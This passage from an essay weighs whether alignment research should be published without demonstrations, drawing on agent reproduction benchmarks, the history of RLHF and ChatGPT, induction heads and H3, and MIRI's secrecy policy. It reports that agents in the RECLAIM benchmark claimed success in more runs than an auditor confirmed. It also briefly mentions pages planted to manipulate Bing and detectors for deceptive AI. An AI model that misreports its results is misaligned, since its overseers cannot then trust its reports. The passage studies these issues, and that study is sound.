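Like Wentworth, one commenter on Leake's post thought that researchers ignore most ideas until someone produces strong evidence or a highly respected colleague vouches for one. On this view, ideas about AI are easy to come by, and the value lies in knowing which are correct. Another commenter agreed, and pointed out that many brilliant insights in the history of deep learning turned out to be useless, including much of the work on Bayesian neural networks.

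In *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* (2023), the alignment researcher Beren also thinks it is often hard to tell from hearing an idea whether it will work, and that some of the best ideas would have sounded stupid to almost everybody. He adds that an apparent gap in the literature may be a place where several doctoral students tried something, failed, and couldn't publish the failure.

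Some experimental evidence supports this. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of AI systems that do research, describes a comparison between ideas from a language model and ideas from human researchers. Judges who saw only the ideas rated the model's as more novel but less feasible. Experts then turned both sets of ideas into finished projects. The model's lead in novelty disappeared, and reviewers preferred the projects based on human ideas.

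If readers can't tell which theories work, publishing a bare theory looks fairly safe. Publishing a demonstration looks costly for the same reason, because it tells them what they couldn't work out by reading. Suppose a share p of plausible ideas work and each takes t months to test. A reader with no evidence about any of them will test 1/p ideas on average before finding one that works, which takes t/p months. A reader who has seen a demonstration spends only t months rebuilding that one idea. Withholding the demonstration therefore costs the reader

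t/p − t = t(1 − p)/p

If one idea in 50 works and each takes two months to test, a team that hasn't been shown which one works will spend an average of 98 months testing ideas that fail before it finds one that succeeds. Fifty teams could finish the search much faster between them, but they would still have to do the work. The delay is also much shorter for the pioneers Byrnes worries about, who recognise good ideas when they see them. If half the ideas a pioneer picks out are good, withholding the demonstration delays the pioneer by only two months on average.

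Beren reaches a different conclusion from Wentworth. He would let researchers call an idea too dangerous to share only if they had strong evidence that it advances capabilities more than a typical paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The idea would also have to work on real systems at scale, not already be reasonably well known, and have no implications for safety. An untested theory hasn't been shown to work at scale, and a demonstration of an alignment method has implications for safety, so an alignment researcher who followed this rule would publish nearly everything. Beren's main reason for the rule is that an idea kept secret gets no critical feedback, so its author may never learn whether it was dangerous.

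### One part of a large project

Even an idea that works may do little by itself. Building a powerful AI system takes a great deal of engineering, and an insight about prediction errors is no use to a team without the computers, data and code to exploit it. In *the problem with infohazards as a concept*, a forum thread about Beren's essay, one participant said that applying a theory is arguably more important than the theory itself, at least outside mathematics. Steelmakers had techniques that worked long before anyone could explain them. Deep learning succeeded largely because people added computing power and data, and its theory still lags behind its practice. If this is typical, readers of an insight published without its application still have most of the work to do.

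Another participant replied that applying the theory may be the easy part. Some fields grow out of a few ideas that can be stated briefly, such as the basic ideas of quantum mechanics or the idea of training very deep networks by gradient descent. Applying such ideas takes far more labour than stating them and may need considerable mathematical talent, but it is fairly straightforward, and many people can work in different directions at once. Publishing such an idea would be dangerous because only labour would remain, and capabilities research has far more of it than alignment does.

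A third participant thought that solving alignment was less like building up a field of knowledge and more like a single engineering project, which requires only the facts useful to it. Small groups do finish large projects, including compilers and game engines, so on this view a private group could solve alignment without the rest of the field reading its work. The comparison is a bit too favourable, because people who write a compiler can run it thousands of times and fix whatever breaks, while a group building an aligned superintelligence might not get a second attempt.

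One of Beren's readers also objected to requiring that a dangerous idea already work at scale. This reader thought the most hazardous AI research was theoretical neuroscience, done by people whose models don't do anything impressive. A complete understanding of the brain would be a recipe for very powerful AI, so each part of it is progress towards that recipe, even if nobody can use the part until the others exist. The fact that a part does nothing today is therefore weak evidence that it is harmless. Since such a part can't be demonstrated yet, someone who fears this kind of research has to worry about publishing the theory.

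### Shannon and the man who shared his office

Participants in the thread also argued about a historical case, Claude Shannon's information theory. Shannon showed that any communication channel has a capacity, measured in bits. If a message contains less information than the channel can carry, a suitable code can get it through with as few errors as one likes. Engineers had generally assumed that different kinds of information needed different kinds of equipment.

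One participant doubted that the theory had made anything practical happen sooner, and asked for a task that would otherwise have taken at least five more years. Another suggested error-correcting codes. In 1950 the mathematician Richard Hamming published a code that adds three check bits to every four bits of message. Three bits can form

2³ = 8

patterns, which is exactly enough to report either that all seven bits are correct or which one of them is wrong. People had sent messages over noisy telegraph lines for most of a century without finding anything so efficient.

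The doubter answered that such codes were of little use before digital computers, and that somebody would soon have found one by listing the possible errors. A cruder scheme would also have done nearly as well. Sending the four bits twice, with one check bit for each copy, takes ten bits where Hamming used seven. If the cost of the electronics halves every two or three years, that 30% saving is worth one to one and a half years of ordinary progress. The other side replied that a better code would have been worth five minutes of work by hand on the early transatlantic telegraph, where operators usually had to send messages several times.

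We can't know what would have happened in the 1940s without Shannon, but his case is still relevant to withholding links between theory and applications. According to one participant, Hamming shared an office with Shannon. That fits Wentworth's expectations, since his estimates excluded a theorist's co-workers. However, any reader could also learn from Shannon's theorem that good codes existed, though it didn't supply one. People normally need a demonstration to learn that a search is worth starting, but here the theory was enough. An author who leaves out the applications but publishes a proof that something is possible may therefore withhold less than she thinks.

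Withholding an idea also achieves little if other people are about to have it. A commenter in the thread, who admitted having no inside knowledge, had heard that staff at the AI safety company Conjecture came up with chain-of-thought prompting and decided it was too hazardous to share. The technique is to have a language model write out its reasoning before it answers, which the commenter thought would be obvious to any schoolteacher. Other researchers published it fairly soon afterwards, so if the story is true, Conjecture delayed hardly anyone by withholding it.

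### What AI agents can rebuild from a paper

People often fail to reproduce machine learning results even when the authors have published a demonstration. In The Gradient's *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning*, Edward Raff describes trying to reproduce 255 papers without using their authors' code. He succeeded with 162, or 64%, and failed with the rest even though he had a description of each method and the authors' claim that it worked.

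AI agents, which are language models that can run programs and act on the results, did worse in early 2025. In a benchmark called PaperBench, they had to replicate 20 papers without the authors' code. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that the best agent scored 21%. On a subset that people also attempted, it scored 27% and the people scored 41%. The review found no later results, so these scores come from models that are well over a year old.

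*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) comes closer to testing what a link is worth, because it varies how much the agent learns about the same improvement. It uses a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. In each of its 19 tasks, an agent starts with the program that held one record and tries to match the next. Some agents get no hint. Others get pseudocode (an outline of the program's steps), a description in words, or something resembling a research paper. The score is the share of the human improvement that the agent recovers:

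(old record − agent's time) / (old record − new record)

The benchmark scores an agent by how much of the human improvement it recovers. If the record fell from ten minutes to eight and the agent gets to 9.6, it scores 0.2. Without hints, agents recovered no more than 20% of the improvement. Hints that included pseudocode helped most, which suggests that having an algorithm helps an agent a good deal. But every hint described a change that had already set a record, so the agents never had to decide whether the idea was any good. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure how much a demonstration adds to an algorithm.

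*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer agents on 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025. Each agent received a paper, any materials released with it, a limited amount of computing time, and one result to reproduce. A separate language model then checked the logs and outputs rather than relying on the agent's report. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest agent overall, reproduced 41% of the papers released with code, data and a trained model, 27% of those where it had to train the model itself, and 12% of those without code. Muse Spark 1.2 did best on the papers without code, at 15%.

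Released code makes a large difference, as expected if it removes most of the work. On an older benchmark that includes only papers whose code is known to work, recent models get nearly everything right. But even the hardest papers in *RECLAIM* came with a full description of the method and a published result, and an agent starting from a theorem would have neither.

Published results are useful for checking a rebuilt method. Agents that successfully rebuilt a method tested the part they had rebuilt against a number in the paper before using much computing time on it. The most common mistake, in 63 of 400 runs, was writing the whole method without checking any part of it this way. An author who withholds her results prevents everyone from making this check.

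These figures probably understate what the best systems can do. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, and ran each agent only once per paper. They had no human baseline, so some of the failures may have been due to problems in the papers. Agents also stopped early, and failed attempts used on average 29% of their computing budget. Stopping early could be easier to fix than a lack of ability.

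The attempts cost about $12 each, or $66 per confirmed success. At these prices, many more people will try. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* is a guide for coding agents in a community project to reproduce the main claims of every paper at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that 1,221 people used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers in 19 days. Automated judges confirmed at least one claim in 51% of the papers and every claim tested in about 12% (266 papers).

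Wentworth thought the median number of people who make any effort to use an idea is zero. For these papers, the median was at least one and the average was about three attempts per paper. But reproducing a claim takes less effort than building on it, and all the papers had passed review at a major conference. Nobody has organised anything similar for obscure alignment theory, though cost is no longer much of an obstacle.

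### Two research questions without published answers

Someone who reads a theory without its application has to do research, which is harder than reproducing a result. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two papers that were not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that predicts from tables of data is given data unlike what it was built for. Such a detector would be close to the one that the commenter on Wentworth's post wanted to test in secret.

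An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and further credit for experiments. It could search the web but couldn't find the answer there. The researchers intervened to fix a bug in the agent's software, extend the deadline by a day, and ask for a more readable draft. Otherwise, the agent did all the engineering itself, including hundreds of experiments. This surprised the project's collaborators. Nine of the 11 who answered had expected it to get stuck on errors it couldn't resolve.

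The original researchers then reviewed the results as if for a conference and rejected both, with scores of two and one out of six. They said the agents had started with hypotheses much like their own early ones. But the agents tested these on small or artificial datasets, dropped the most ambitious within ten hours, and never fundamentally changed course after that. In the detector project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found none that worked, and concluded that no such signal would help. An AI reviewer pointed out that six failed attempts don't establish this. The agent usually responded to such criticism by adding caveats. Both runs ended with more than half the model budget unspent.

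The agents had reasonable ideas and could write the programs to test them, but they couldn't tell which ideas to keep working on. This is good evidence that ideas are easy to come by. With a demonstration, the agents would have known which to pursue. In this respect, withholding a demonstration may slow an agent down more than a patient human, because the agent abandons a good idea after one weak test and a person might try again.

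Two projects is a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software and saw nearly all the same failures, so the first model's weaknesses don't fully explain them.

Anthropic and OpenAI describe a similar division of labour. According to Salunkhe and colleagues, both say their researchers increasingly let agents run experiments but still judge which results to trust. OpenAI also said in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. That figure is the company's own, and Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI's 81-page technical document on the models doesn't mention the contribution.

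### When testing is cheap

If agents keep improving, the time to test an idea, t in the earlier calculation, will fall. Suppose it falls from two months to two days. With one good idea in 50, withholding the demonstration would then delay a reader by 98 days instead of 98 months. Readers would still learn from the demonstration which idea works, but without it they could find out much sooner than before.

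Obscurity would also protect less if AI agents could test ideas, since it depends on people having no time for unproven theories. A company could have agents try every theorem on an alignment forum, whether or not anyone there had recommended it. At the *RECLAIM* price of $12 an attempt, trying 50 ideas would cost about $600, though real tests of new ideas would usually cost more. An AI system trained on the forum's posts wouldn't need to come across the paper.

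The same is true of a private demonstration. If a researcher tests her detector on ImageNet and tells no one, somebody else with the published theory and a capable agent might get the same result in a weekend. And if word gets out that the test succeeded, others will know it is worth letting their agents keep trying. But agents also make it easier for her to test her own ideas, so she has less excuse for publishing a theory without first checking what it can do.

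Tests that are easy to run help readers only if they can believe the results. In *RECLAIM*, agents claimed success in 128 runs, but the auditor confirmed only 73. Suppose a company tests 1,000 theories, 20 of which work. If its agents recognise eight of the 20 but also report success for one in ten of the other 980, the company gets 106 apparent successes, 98 of them false. Someone has to sort through them, and without a demonstration they have no published number to compare the results with.

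This protection is weaker for many capabilities uses. An engineer who wants a model to train faster can time it, so false successes are easy to catch. Agents are already good at tasks with a clear score. Kirgis and colleagues cite a 2026 report by the company Prime Intellect that its agents beat the human baseline in the same training competition where agents without hints had done badly a year earlier. This is again a company's own result, and the two tests had different rules. Some alignment problems also have a clear score, such as training a strong model with supervision from a weaker one, and agents have done well on those too. But it is much harder to score whether a detector will catch a system that is trying to deceive its developers. As testing gets easier, the gap between theory and practice may therefore close sooner for capabilities than for alignment. Publishing theory without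 its applications would then be riskier, and less useful to the people the theory was meant for.

An experiment could test whether withholding applications still slows agents down. Researchers could take theories whose applications exist but aren't public, as Kirgis and colleagues did with their two questions, and mix in some theories that are known to fail. Some agents would get only the theory, while others would also get one of three things, either a sentence naming the use, the algorithm, or the full results. If agents with only the theory kept failing as models improved and budgets grew, while agents with the results usually succeeded, withholding demonstrations would still be causing a delay. The delay would be very short if agents with only the theory succeeded a few days later.

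## Have published alignment ideas advanced AI capabilities?

People have had years to look for uses for published alignment work, and they have found some. Alignment researchers at OpenAI developed RLHF, which the company later used to train ChatGPT. Interpretability researchers discovered induction heads, a mechanism inside language models, and a mostly Stanford group used this discovery to design a competitor to the transformer. Most alignment theory has no known use outside the field, though AI agents may soon find uses for theories that people have ignored.

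### From a blog post to ChatGPT

RLHF starts with people comparing pairs of outputs and choosing the one they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each output a score r that predicts these choices. The usual formula for the chance that people prefer output A to output B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

The chance is 50% if the scores are equal and about 73% if A scores one point higher. The system then learns by trial and error to produce outputs that score well. People have to judge only a small share of the outputs, because the reward model scores the rest.

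Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, first posted about the idea in 2015. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) recalls that most machine learning researchers he spoke to before 2017, and many alignment researchers, thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments. He considered testing the idea with feedback generated by a program, but his manager, Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, persuaded him that feedback from real people would be more compelling. In the 2017 experiments, people compared short video clips of systems playing Atari games and controlling simulated robots, and the method worked surprisingly well.

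RLHF took longer to develop for language models. A prototype built in mid-2017, before the transformer came out, didn't look promising enough to scale up. A larger team under Geoffrey Irving finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019, and Christiano's team then refined the method until it seemed ready for products. Other OpenAI staff put it into production. ChatGPT followed in November 2022, and the bank UBS estimated it had 100 million monthly users two months after launch.

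The 2015 post explained the method's purpose, so it already linked theory to application, but doubters had no reason to change their minds until an experiment showed that a practical amount of feedback was enough. Under Wentworth's rule, Christiano could have published the post but should have withheld the 2017 results. Even those results didn't lead to rapid adoption. One person who replied to him claimed that before ChatGPT, no capabilities-focused company except Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff, had set up its own RLHF training. That claim is too strong, since DeepMind had described Sparrow, a chatbot trained this way, two months before ChatGPT. But the whole industry paid attention only when ChatGPT became popular, five years after the first paper.

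### A few days, by his own estimate

Christiano still defends the work. He thinks researchers can't make much progress on harder alignment problems until they have tried the basic solutions and seen how they fail. More ambitious proposals use many of the same parts. In debate, for example, AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge and still have to learn from the judge's expensive decisions.

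He made what he called a wild guess about the harm. He thought his work on RLHF and early language models probably put him among the 100 people who had done most to speed up AI, though not among the top ten. He guessed that this work sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. They cover only his own work, so the effect of everyone who worked on RLHF would be larger.

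The estimate is low partly because he thinks others would have developed RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially, or would have used something cruder that worked nearly as well. He also argues that holding back useful methods has a downside. If AI systems seem less capable than they are, people will underestimate them for longer and then advance more abruptly when they find out. He expects most effective safety work to happen when systems are close to being dangerous, so he values extra time then more than extra time earlier. Both arguments depend on how the rest of AI development goes, and he didn't claim he could prove either.

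Christiano thought the most compelling argument against the value of the early work was that his team could have waited for larger models and worked in the meantime on something better suited to small ones. He had expected debate and related methods to start giving interesting results with fairly small language models, but he underestimated the necessary size by a factor of about 100, so most of the follow-up research had to wait. If the argument is right, RLHF's early arrival helped alignment less than he had hoped, which matters for the decision to publish even if publishing sped up AI progress by only a few days.

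### How much of ChatGPT was RLHF?

The most persistent critic in the replies to Christiano's retrospective thought a few days was far too low. He argued that ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft and added about $10 billion to investment in AI capabilities, and he credited RLHF with at least half of that. Christiano at first found the $10 billion figure unreasonable. But the critic was counting nearly everything companies and governments spent on AI, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so $10 billion was only 2% to 5% of the total. Christiano was probably happy to accept the figure on that basis.

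They then tried to estimate how much sooner the money would bring AGI. Christiano guessed that releasing ChatGPT had brought it closer by 1 to 4 weeks. The critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the new money was aimed more directly at AGI than most AI spending and saw some chance that the race between companies would have a much larger effect. If RLHF deserves half the credit, the critic's figure for RLHF alone is 4 to 8 weeks. All these numbers are guesses, but the two had seemed to disagree strongly and ended up within a few months of each other. Another participant thought the spending total was inflated and that the large technology companies would invest closer to $50 billion in 2023, which would make $10 billion a much larger share of the total.

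RLHF's share of the credit is easier to investigate, because OpenAI released two similar models that it trained differently. Text-davinci-002 learned by imitating outputs that human reviewers had rated highly, while the later text-davinci-003 learned by reinforcement from a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement, and thought ChatGPT would have done about as well if it had learned from good sample conversations. He thought it succeeded mostly because anyone could easily talk to it and the public hadn't noticed how good language models already were. One user who had tested both kinds of model disagreed, having found ChatGPT much better at dialogue on the day it came out.

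The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI may have changed the training data between the two models or improved the later one in other ways. The earlier model also depended on human ratings, so it shows how good a model can be without reinforcement learning but is little evidence about models trained without human feedback. A method can also make little difference to typical answers but a large difference to the worst ones, which are the ones that embarrass a company.

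The critic thought Microsoft's Bing chatbot, released early in 2023, settled the matter. According to an outside guess about its training, Microsoft had used the best available alternative to RLHF, and the critic called the result economically unviable. Others replied that Microsoft seemed to have trained it badly. Bing repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not, and hostile users were planting web pages for it to find. The critic offered to bet that even after further training without RLHF, Bing would still have much worse failures than ChatGPT. Bing was a reasonable case to examine, but nobody in the discussion knew how Microsoft had trained it.

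Another objection to the claim that others would have developed RLHF anyway was that it would mean Christiano's work did no harm but also no good. He answered that nearly everything in science and engineering would have happened eventually, and that the main effect anyone has is to make it happen sooner. This is right, but it applies to the harm as much as to the benefit.

### How induction heads work

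The second case began with a 2022 paper by Olsson, Elhage and colleagues. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* examines how transformers use earlier text, and doesn't propose a better model. A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its predictions improve as it processes more of a document, which is called in-context learning. The paper measures this by subtracting the model's average error at the 50th token from its average error at the 500th, so a more negative score means that the model benefits more from the extra text.

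Induction heads are attention heads that continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". An attention head in an earlier layer marks each token with the identity of the token before it, so "sat" carries the information that it followed "cat". At the second "cat", the induction head attends to the token with that mark, "sat", and makes the model more likely to predict it. The same procedure works on a repeated string of random tokens, so it doesn't rely on memorised common phrases.

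Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning. They examined 34 transformers during training and disabled individual attention heads more than 50,000 times. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short period early in training, when most of the improvement in in-context learning also happened. When the researchers changed the design so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement shifted too. Disabling the heads in small models greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models the evidence was only correlational, and they call their overall case preliminary and indirect.

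The researchers, who worked at Anthropic, said they did the work for safety reasons. Sudden changes during training could also produce dangerous abilities without warning, and the researchers hoped to learn from watching one such change closely.

### What H3's designers did with them

Less than ten months later, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used the finding to improve a different kind of network. Attention compares each token with every earlier one, so a text twice as long takes about four times as much work. A state space model reads the text in order and keeps a running summary of fixed size. If u is the current input and x the summary, the update is

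xᵢ = Axᵢ₋₁ + Buᵢ

where A determines what happens to the old summary and B how the new input enters it. The work grows only slightly faster than the length of the text, but these models had been clearly worse than transformers at language.

To find out why, Fu and colleagues gave small models two artificial tests. In the induction test, a special symbol appears in a string of letters, and when it appears again the model must give the letter that followed it the first time. In the recall test, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then "a", and must answer "2". They cited Olsson and colleagues' claim that the ability to solve tasks like these accounts for most of a transformer's in-context learning. Two existing state space designs, S4D and Gated State Spaces, did poorly. Fu and colleagues concluded that such models had trouble remembering what came after an event and comparing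 tokens far apart in the text.

H3 adds both abilities. If Q, K and V are three signals computed from the input, its output in the simplest case is

Q × D(S(K) × V)

S is a state space model that stores the last few inputs, and D is one that can retain information for the whole text. In the recall example, when the model reads "2", S still holds the preceding "a", so the first multiplication passes "2" to D, which stores it. When "a" appears again, the second multiplication releases the stored "2" as the answer. S connects each token with the one before it, roughly as the earlier attention head does in a transformer.

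The table shows results on the two tests and the perplexity of larger models trained on web text. Guessing would score 5% and 25% on the tests, respectively. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.

| Model | Induction test | Recall test | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
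| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | not tested | not tested | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | not tested | not tested | 19.6 |

H3 narrowed the gap between state space models and transformers from 3.4 points to 0.4, and with two attention layers added, it beat the transformer by one point. Gated State Spaces had done barely better than chance on the induction test, but with two attention layers it also beat the transformer and finished 0.2 points behind the H3 hybrid. Attention can already do what H3 was designed to add, so the finding about induction heads explains much of the gain in the pure model but perhaps very little in the hybrid, which the group went on to scale up.

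The largest hybrid had 2.7 billion parameters. Without worked examples, it averaged 56.8% on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. Two transformers of the same size averaged 54.6% and 55.5%. Other groups had trained those transformers, so some of the difference may come from training rather than design. A smaller hybrid generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a comparable transformer, at 1,240 tokens a second against 520. That speed comes from how state space models work, not from anything learned by studying induction heads.

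### What became of H3

H3 was soon superseded. *Mamba* (2023) replaced its fixed rule for updating the summary with one that depends on the input, so the model can keep some information and discard the rest. A survey, *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), describes H3 as the last and most successful attempt to do without this selection. In a test where models had to copy certain tokens and ignore the filler between them, *Mamba* reports that an H3 model scored 57.0% with its original layer and 99.7% with the new one.

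*Mamba* also uses the induction task to test its new layer, crediting Olsson and colleagues. A two-layer model trained on sequences of 256 tokens solved the task perfectly in tests that ran to sequences of more than a million tokens. So a year after H3, capabilities researchers were still using the Anthropic finding as a quick way to check whether a design was missing something important.

In 2023 there was little sign that this work would matter commercially. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post about H3, said this type of architecture was unlikely to become the state of the art. The prediction still looks right for pure state space models, but hybrids have spread. *The Key Handoff* (2026), a study of how hybrid language models retrieve information, cites Nemotron-H, a family of Nvidia models from 2025 that combine Mamba layers with attention. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes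 a hybrid with 7.7 billion parameters. The companies with the strongest models mostly don't publish their designs, so outsiders can't tell how widely hybrids are used.

Even if hybrids become standard, the research on induction heads will deserve only a small part of the credit. H3's designers also drew on linear attention, an earlier attempt to reduce the computation transformers need, and the recall test comes from a 2016 paper unrelated to alignment. The Anthropic paper added a reason to believe that these small artificial tests measured something important about real language models, which can still help a researcher a lot when there are many possible faults to investigate.

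The case also suggests that authors can't always protect a result by leaving out its application. Olsson and colleagues never explained how to build a better state space model, and experts outside Anthropic worked it out in months. Those experts resembled Byrnes's rocket builder because they were already trying to make these models competitive. But the paper contained far more than theory. It described a specific mechanism and gave extensive evidence that real models use it, so the H3 group didn't have to guess whether the idea was any good.

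### Other uses of interpretability

In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan report that induction heads were a core motivation for two capabilities papers, as the papers' authors confirmed. They knew of very few other capability gains that would not have happened without research on the insides of particular networks. The H3 architecture was one of their reasons for writing the post. Another architecture, Hyena, built on H3. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* quotes Hyena's designers as saying that their work would not have been possible without inspiring research on how transformers work, including the induction heads paper.

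Such thanks are good evidence of influence, since the authors had little reason to invent it. They are weaker evidence that the work was necessary, because researchers are often generous in their acknowledgements and may remember a famous paper as more important than it was.

In the discussion of H3, one commenter said that earlier researchers had also credited interpretability for improvements, but that none of these improvements had contributed to state-of-the-art models. Attempts to build extra structure into networks nearly always stop helping as the networks grow. The commenter concluded that H3 should not change anyone's mind much, but that because so few improvements last, a single one that did could have a very large effect. Attention and layer normalisation, which keeps a network's internal numbers in a manageable range, are examples of added structure that lasted, and nearly every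 language model now uses them.

Another participant argued that interpretability had done no more for alignment than for capabilities. The only new alignment method he knew to have come from it was activation addition, which steers a model by adding a chosen set of numbers to its internal ones, though others suggested a few more, such as methods for editing facts a model has learned. He blamed the way researchers choose their questions. He said Anthropic had tried to understand transformers in general and had helped capabilities researchers, while a group that studied only how networks represent values had produced something for alignment. He had only one example of each approach, so his explanation is mostly a hunch. Chan replied that it was unfair to judge general research by whether it had already solved a specific problem.

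More recently, researchers have begun using measurements of a network's internals to decide how to train it. In one *Patterning* experiment, Wang and Murfet strengthened the induction circuit, the same mechanism that had inspired H3. But they worked with tiny models, and a stronger induction circuit doesn't by itself make a better language model.

### The theories nobody used

Far more alignment ideas have had no visible effect on mainstream AI. Logical induction is a good example because it was impressive mathematics and MIRI published it in full in 2016. It treats probabilities for unproven mathematical statements as market prices, and requires that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits from them while risking a limited amount. There is an algorithm that meets this requirement, but it is far too slow to be useful, and the theory still has no known application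 in commercial systems. Singular learning theory has produced measurements of real networks, but none of its uses has yet reached a large commercial model.

Some alignment research also became less relevant once RLHF worked. Christiano thinks much of the earlier work addressed problems that RLHF already solves, and that it would be needed only if learning from human judgments took an impractical amount of data. Those papers turned out to have little use for either alignment or capabilities.

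Dividing the two successes by the number of alignment papers would give a poor estimate of the risk of publishing, because RLHF's effect on the industry may exceed that of all the other cases combined. The cases are still relevant to links, since both RLHF and induction heads reached capabilities researchers with experiments on working systems. There is no equally well-documented case in which a purely theoretical alignment paper, with no algorithm or demonstration, led outsiders to a major capabilities advance. This fits Wentworth's view that most theory is safe to publish, although some of the theory is only a few years old and researchers may have kept the most dangerous parts private, as MIRI did.

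### What would have happened anyway

To estimate how much a publication sped up AI, one has to compare what happened with what would have happened without it. Suppose the publication makes an advance arrive d years sooner, and the advance raises the speed of AI progress by a fraction g. During those d years, progress is faster than it would have been, so later developments arrive sooner by about

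g × d

If RLHF arrived one year early and made progress 2% faster during that year, it brought later systems forward by about a week. If it arrived five years early, with the same speedup, it brought them forward by about five weeks. The disputes over ChatGPT were mainly about the size of the speedup, but how early RLHF arrived matters just as much and is harder to observe. For H3, both may be small, because the architecture was obsolete within a year and its designers already had the recall test. Someone who thinks H3 was an essential step towards today's hybrids would estimate a larger effect.

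There is some evidence about d. If several groups find the same thing independently at about the same time, each of them probably made little difference. If an idea has been public for years and nobody has tried it, the first group to try it may have made it happen much sooner. RLHF seems closer to the second case in its early years, since the idea had attracted little interest by 2017. By 2022, it seems more likely that others would have developed it anyway, because chatbots were becoming good enough for companies to care how they behaved. Christiano thought that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good without him. His critic replied that Schulman was also concerned about safety, so his example doesn't show what people with no interest in alignment would have done.

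Influence can also be too diffuse to trace. In the discussion of *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, one commenter noted that university courses in machine learning often assign Chris Olah's articles on interpretability, and thought the articles made students better engineers. Another doubted it, and expected good engineers to recommend guides to debugging and software libraries instead. They discussed a bet on whether a survey of leading engineers would place any of Olah's articles among the ten most recommended readings. Such a survey would show which articles engineers value, but it couldn't measure how much the articles sped up their work.

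The public record is most likely to miss what happens inside companies. The H3 group were academics, who gain from publishing and are expected to cite their sources. An engineer at an AI company who reads about induction heads and changes the training data has no reason to tell anyone. If Tan is right that companies hold alignment results they can't publish, the most useful examples may be the least visible. One commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post suspected that Anthropic's interpretability team felt considerable pressure to produce insights useful to the rest of the company. Another thought the team probably chose its research almost freely, and that any influence came through hiring and the company's culture. Neither relied on inside information, and the published papers don't show which of them was right.

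Companies also keep quiet about their failures. If engineers at five companies tried and failed to improve a model using an interpretability finding, outsiders would be as unlikely to hear of it as of a success. A count of published examples therefore misses some failures as well as some successes, so readers can't use it to judge how often such findings help.

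## What secrecy costs alignment research

Keeping alignment research private slows down other alignment researchers as well as the people building stronger systems. MIRI is the most useful case, because it predicted the drawbacks when it announced its nondisclosed-by-default policy in 2018 and later reported how the research had gone. Soares listed five drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and evaluate researchers, to speed up other people's work, to get feedback, and to raise money, and the secrecy itself would complicate logistics and relations with outsiders. He hoped to offset some of the damage to recruiting and wasn't very worried about slowing other people down, but he expected MIRI to face the other three drawbacks in full. He still thought secrecy would speed up MIRI's research overall.

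### Hiring and money after 2018

MIRI kept hiring, and nearly met its target of ten new research staff by the end of 2019, having added eight by then with a ninth due to start. Hiring took effort. In 2018, MIRI ran eight workshops for programmers, which led to one full-time hire and four internships. It also hosted nine interns for about two and a half months each. An organisation can judge candidates by working alongside them, without either side publishing anything, but this is expensive and only reaches people it invites.

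Donations to MIRI fell by 12% in 2018, to just over $5.1 million, and the number of new donors fell by 27%. Secrecy probably didn't cause the drop, since MIRI didn't announce the policy until November and a cryptocurrency boom had inflated the 2017 total. By December 2020, MIRI had received about $6.4 million for the year, more than two thirds of it from the foundation Open Philanthropy. It decided not to hold a winter fundraiser that year and didn't hold one until late 2025. MIRI might have raised more with public results, but it wasn't short of money while the private research was under way.

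Secrecy may have had more effect on who donated. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, one reader asked for a list of outputs and budgets, including at least the hours spent on projects too dangerous to describe. The reader thought withholding work might be reasonable with large private donors but was a poor way to raise money from the public. Someone giving $100 usually can't ask questions in confidence the way a foundation can. A MIRI employee replied that MIRI didn't publish complete lists because it wanted the freedom to try unusual projects without justifying each one, not because it feared speeding up AI.

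In *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, Axios (2018) called the policy the most extreme reaction it had seen to worries about publishing dangerous work.

Outsiders also lost a way to judge MIRI's progress. Scott Garrabrant, who led its more theoretical research, predicted how much progress its 2018 publications would show in five areas. He later judged that they matched his predictions in two areas and fell short in three. But MIRI had kept more of its research private than he expected, so the scores were a poor measure of its overall progress. MIRI made no predictions for 2019 because it couldn't tell what it would disclose.

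### What became of the private research

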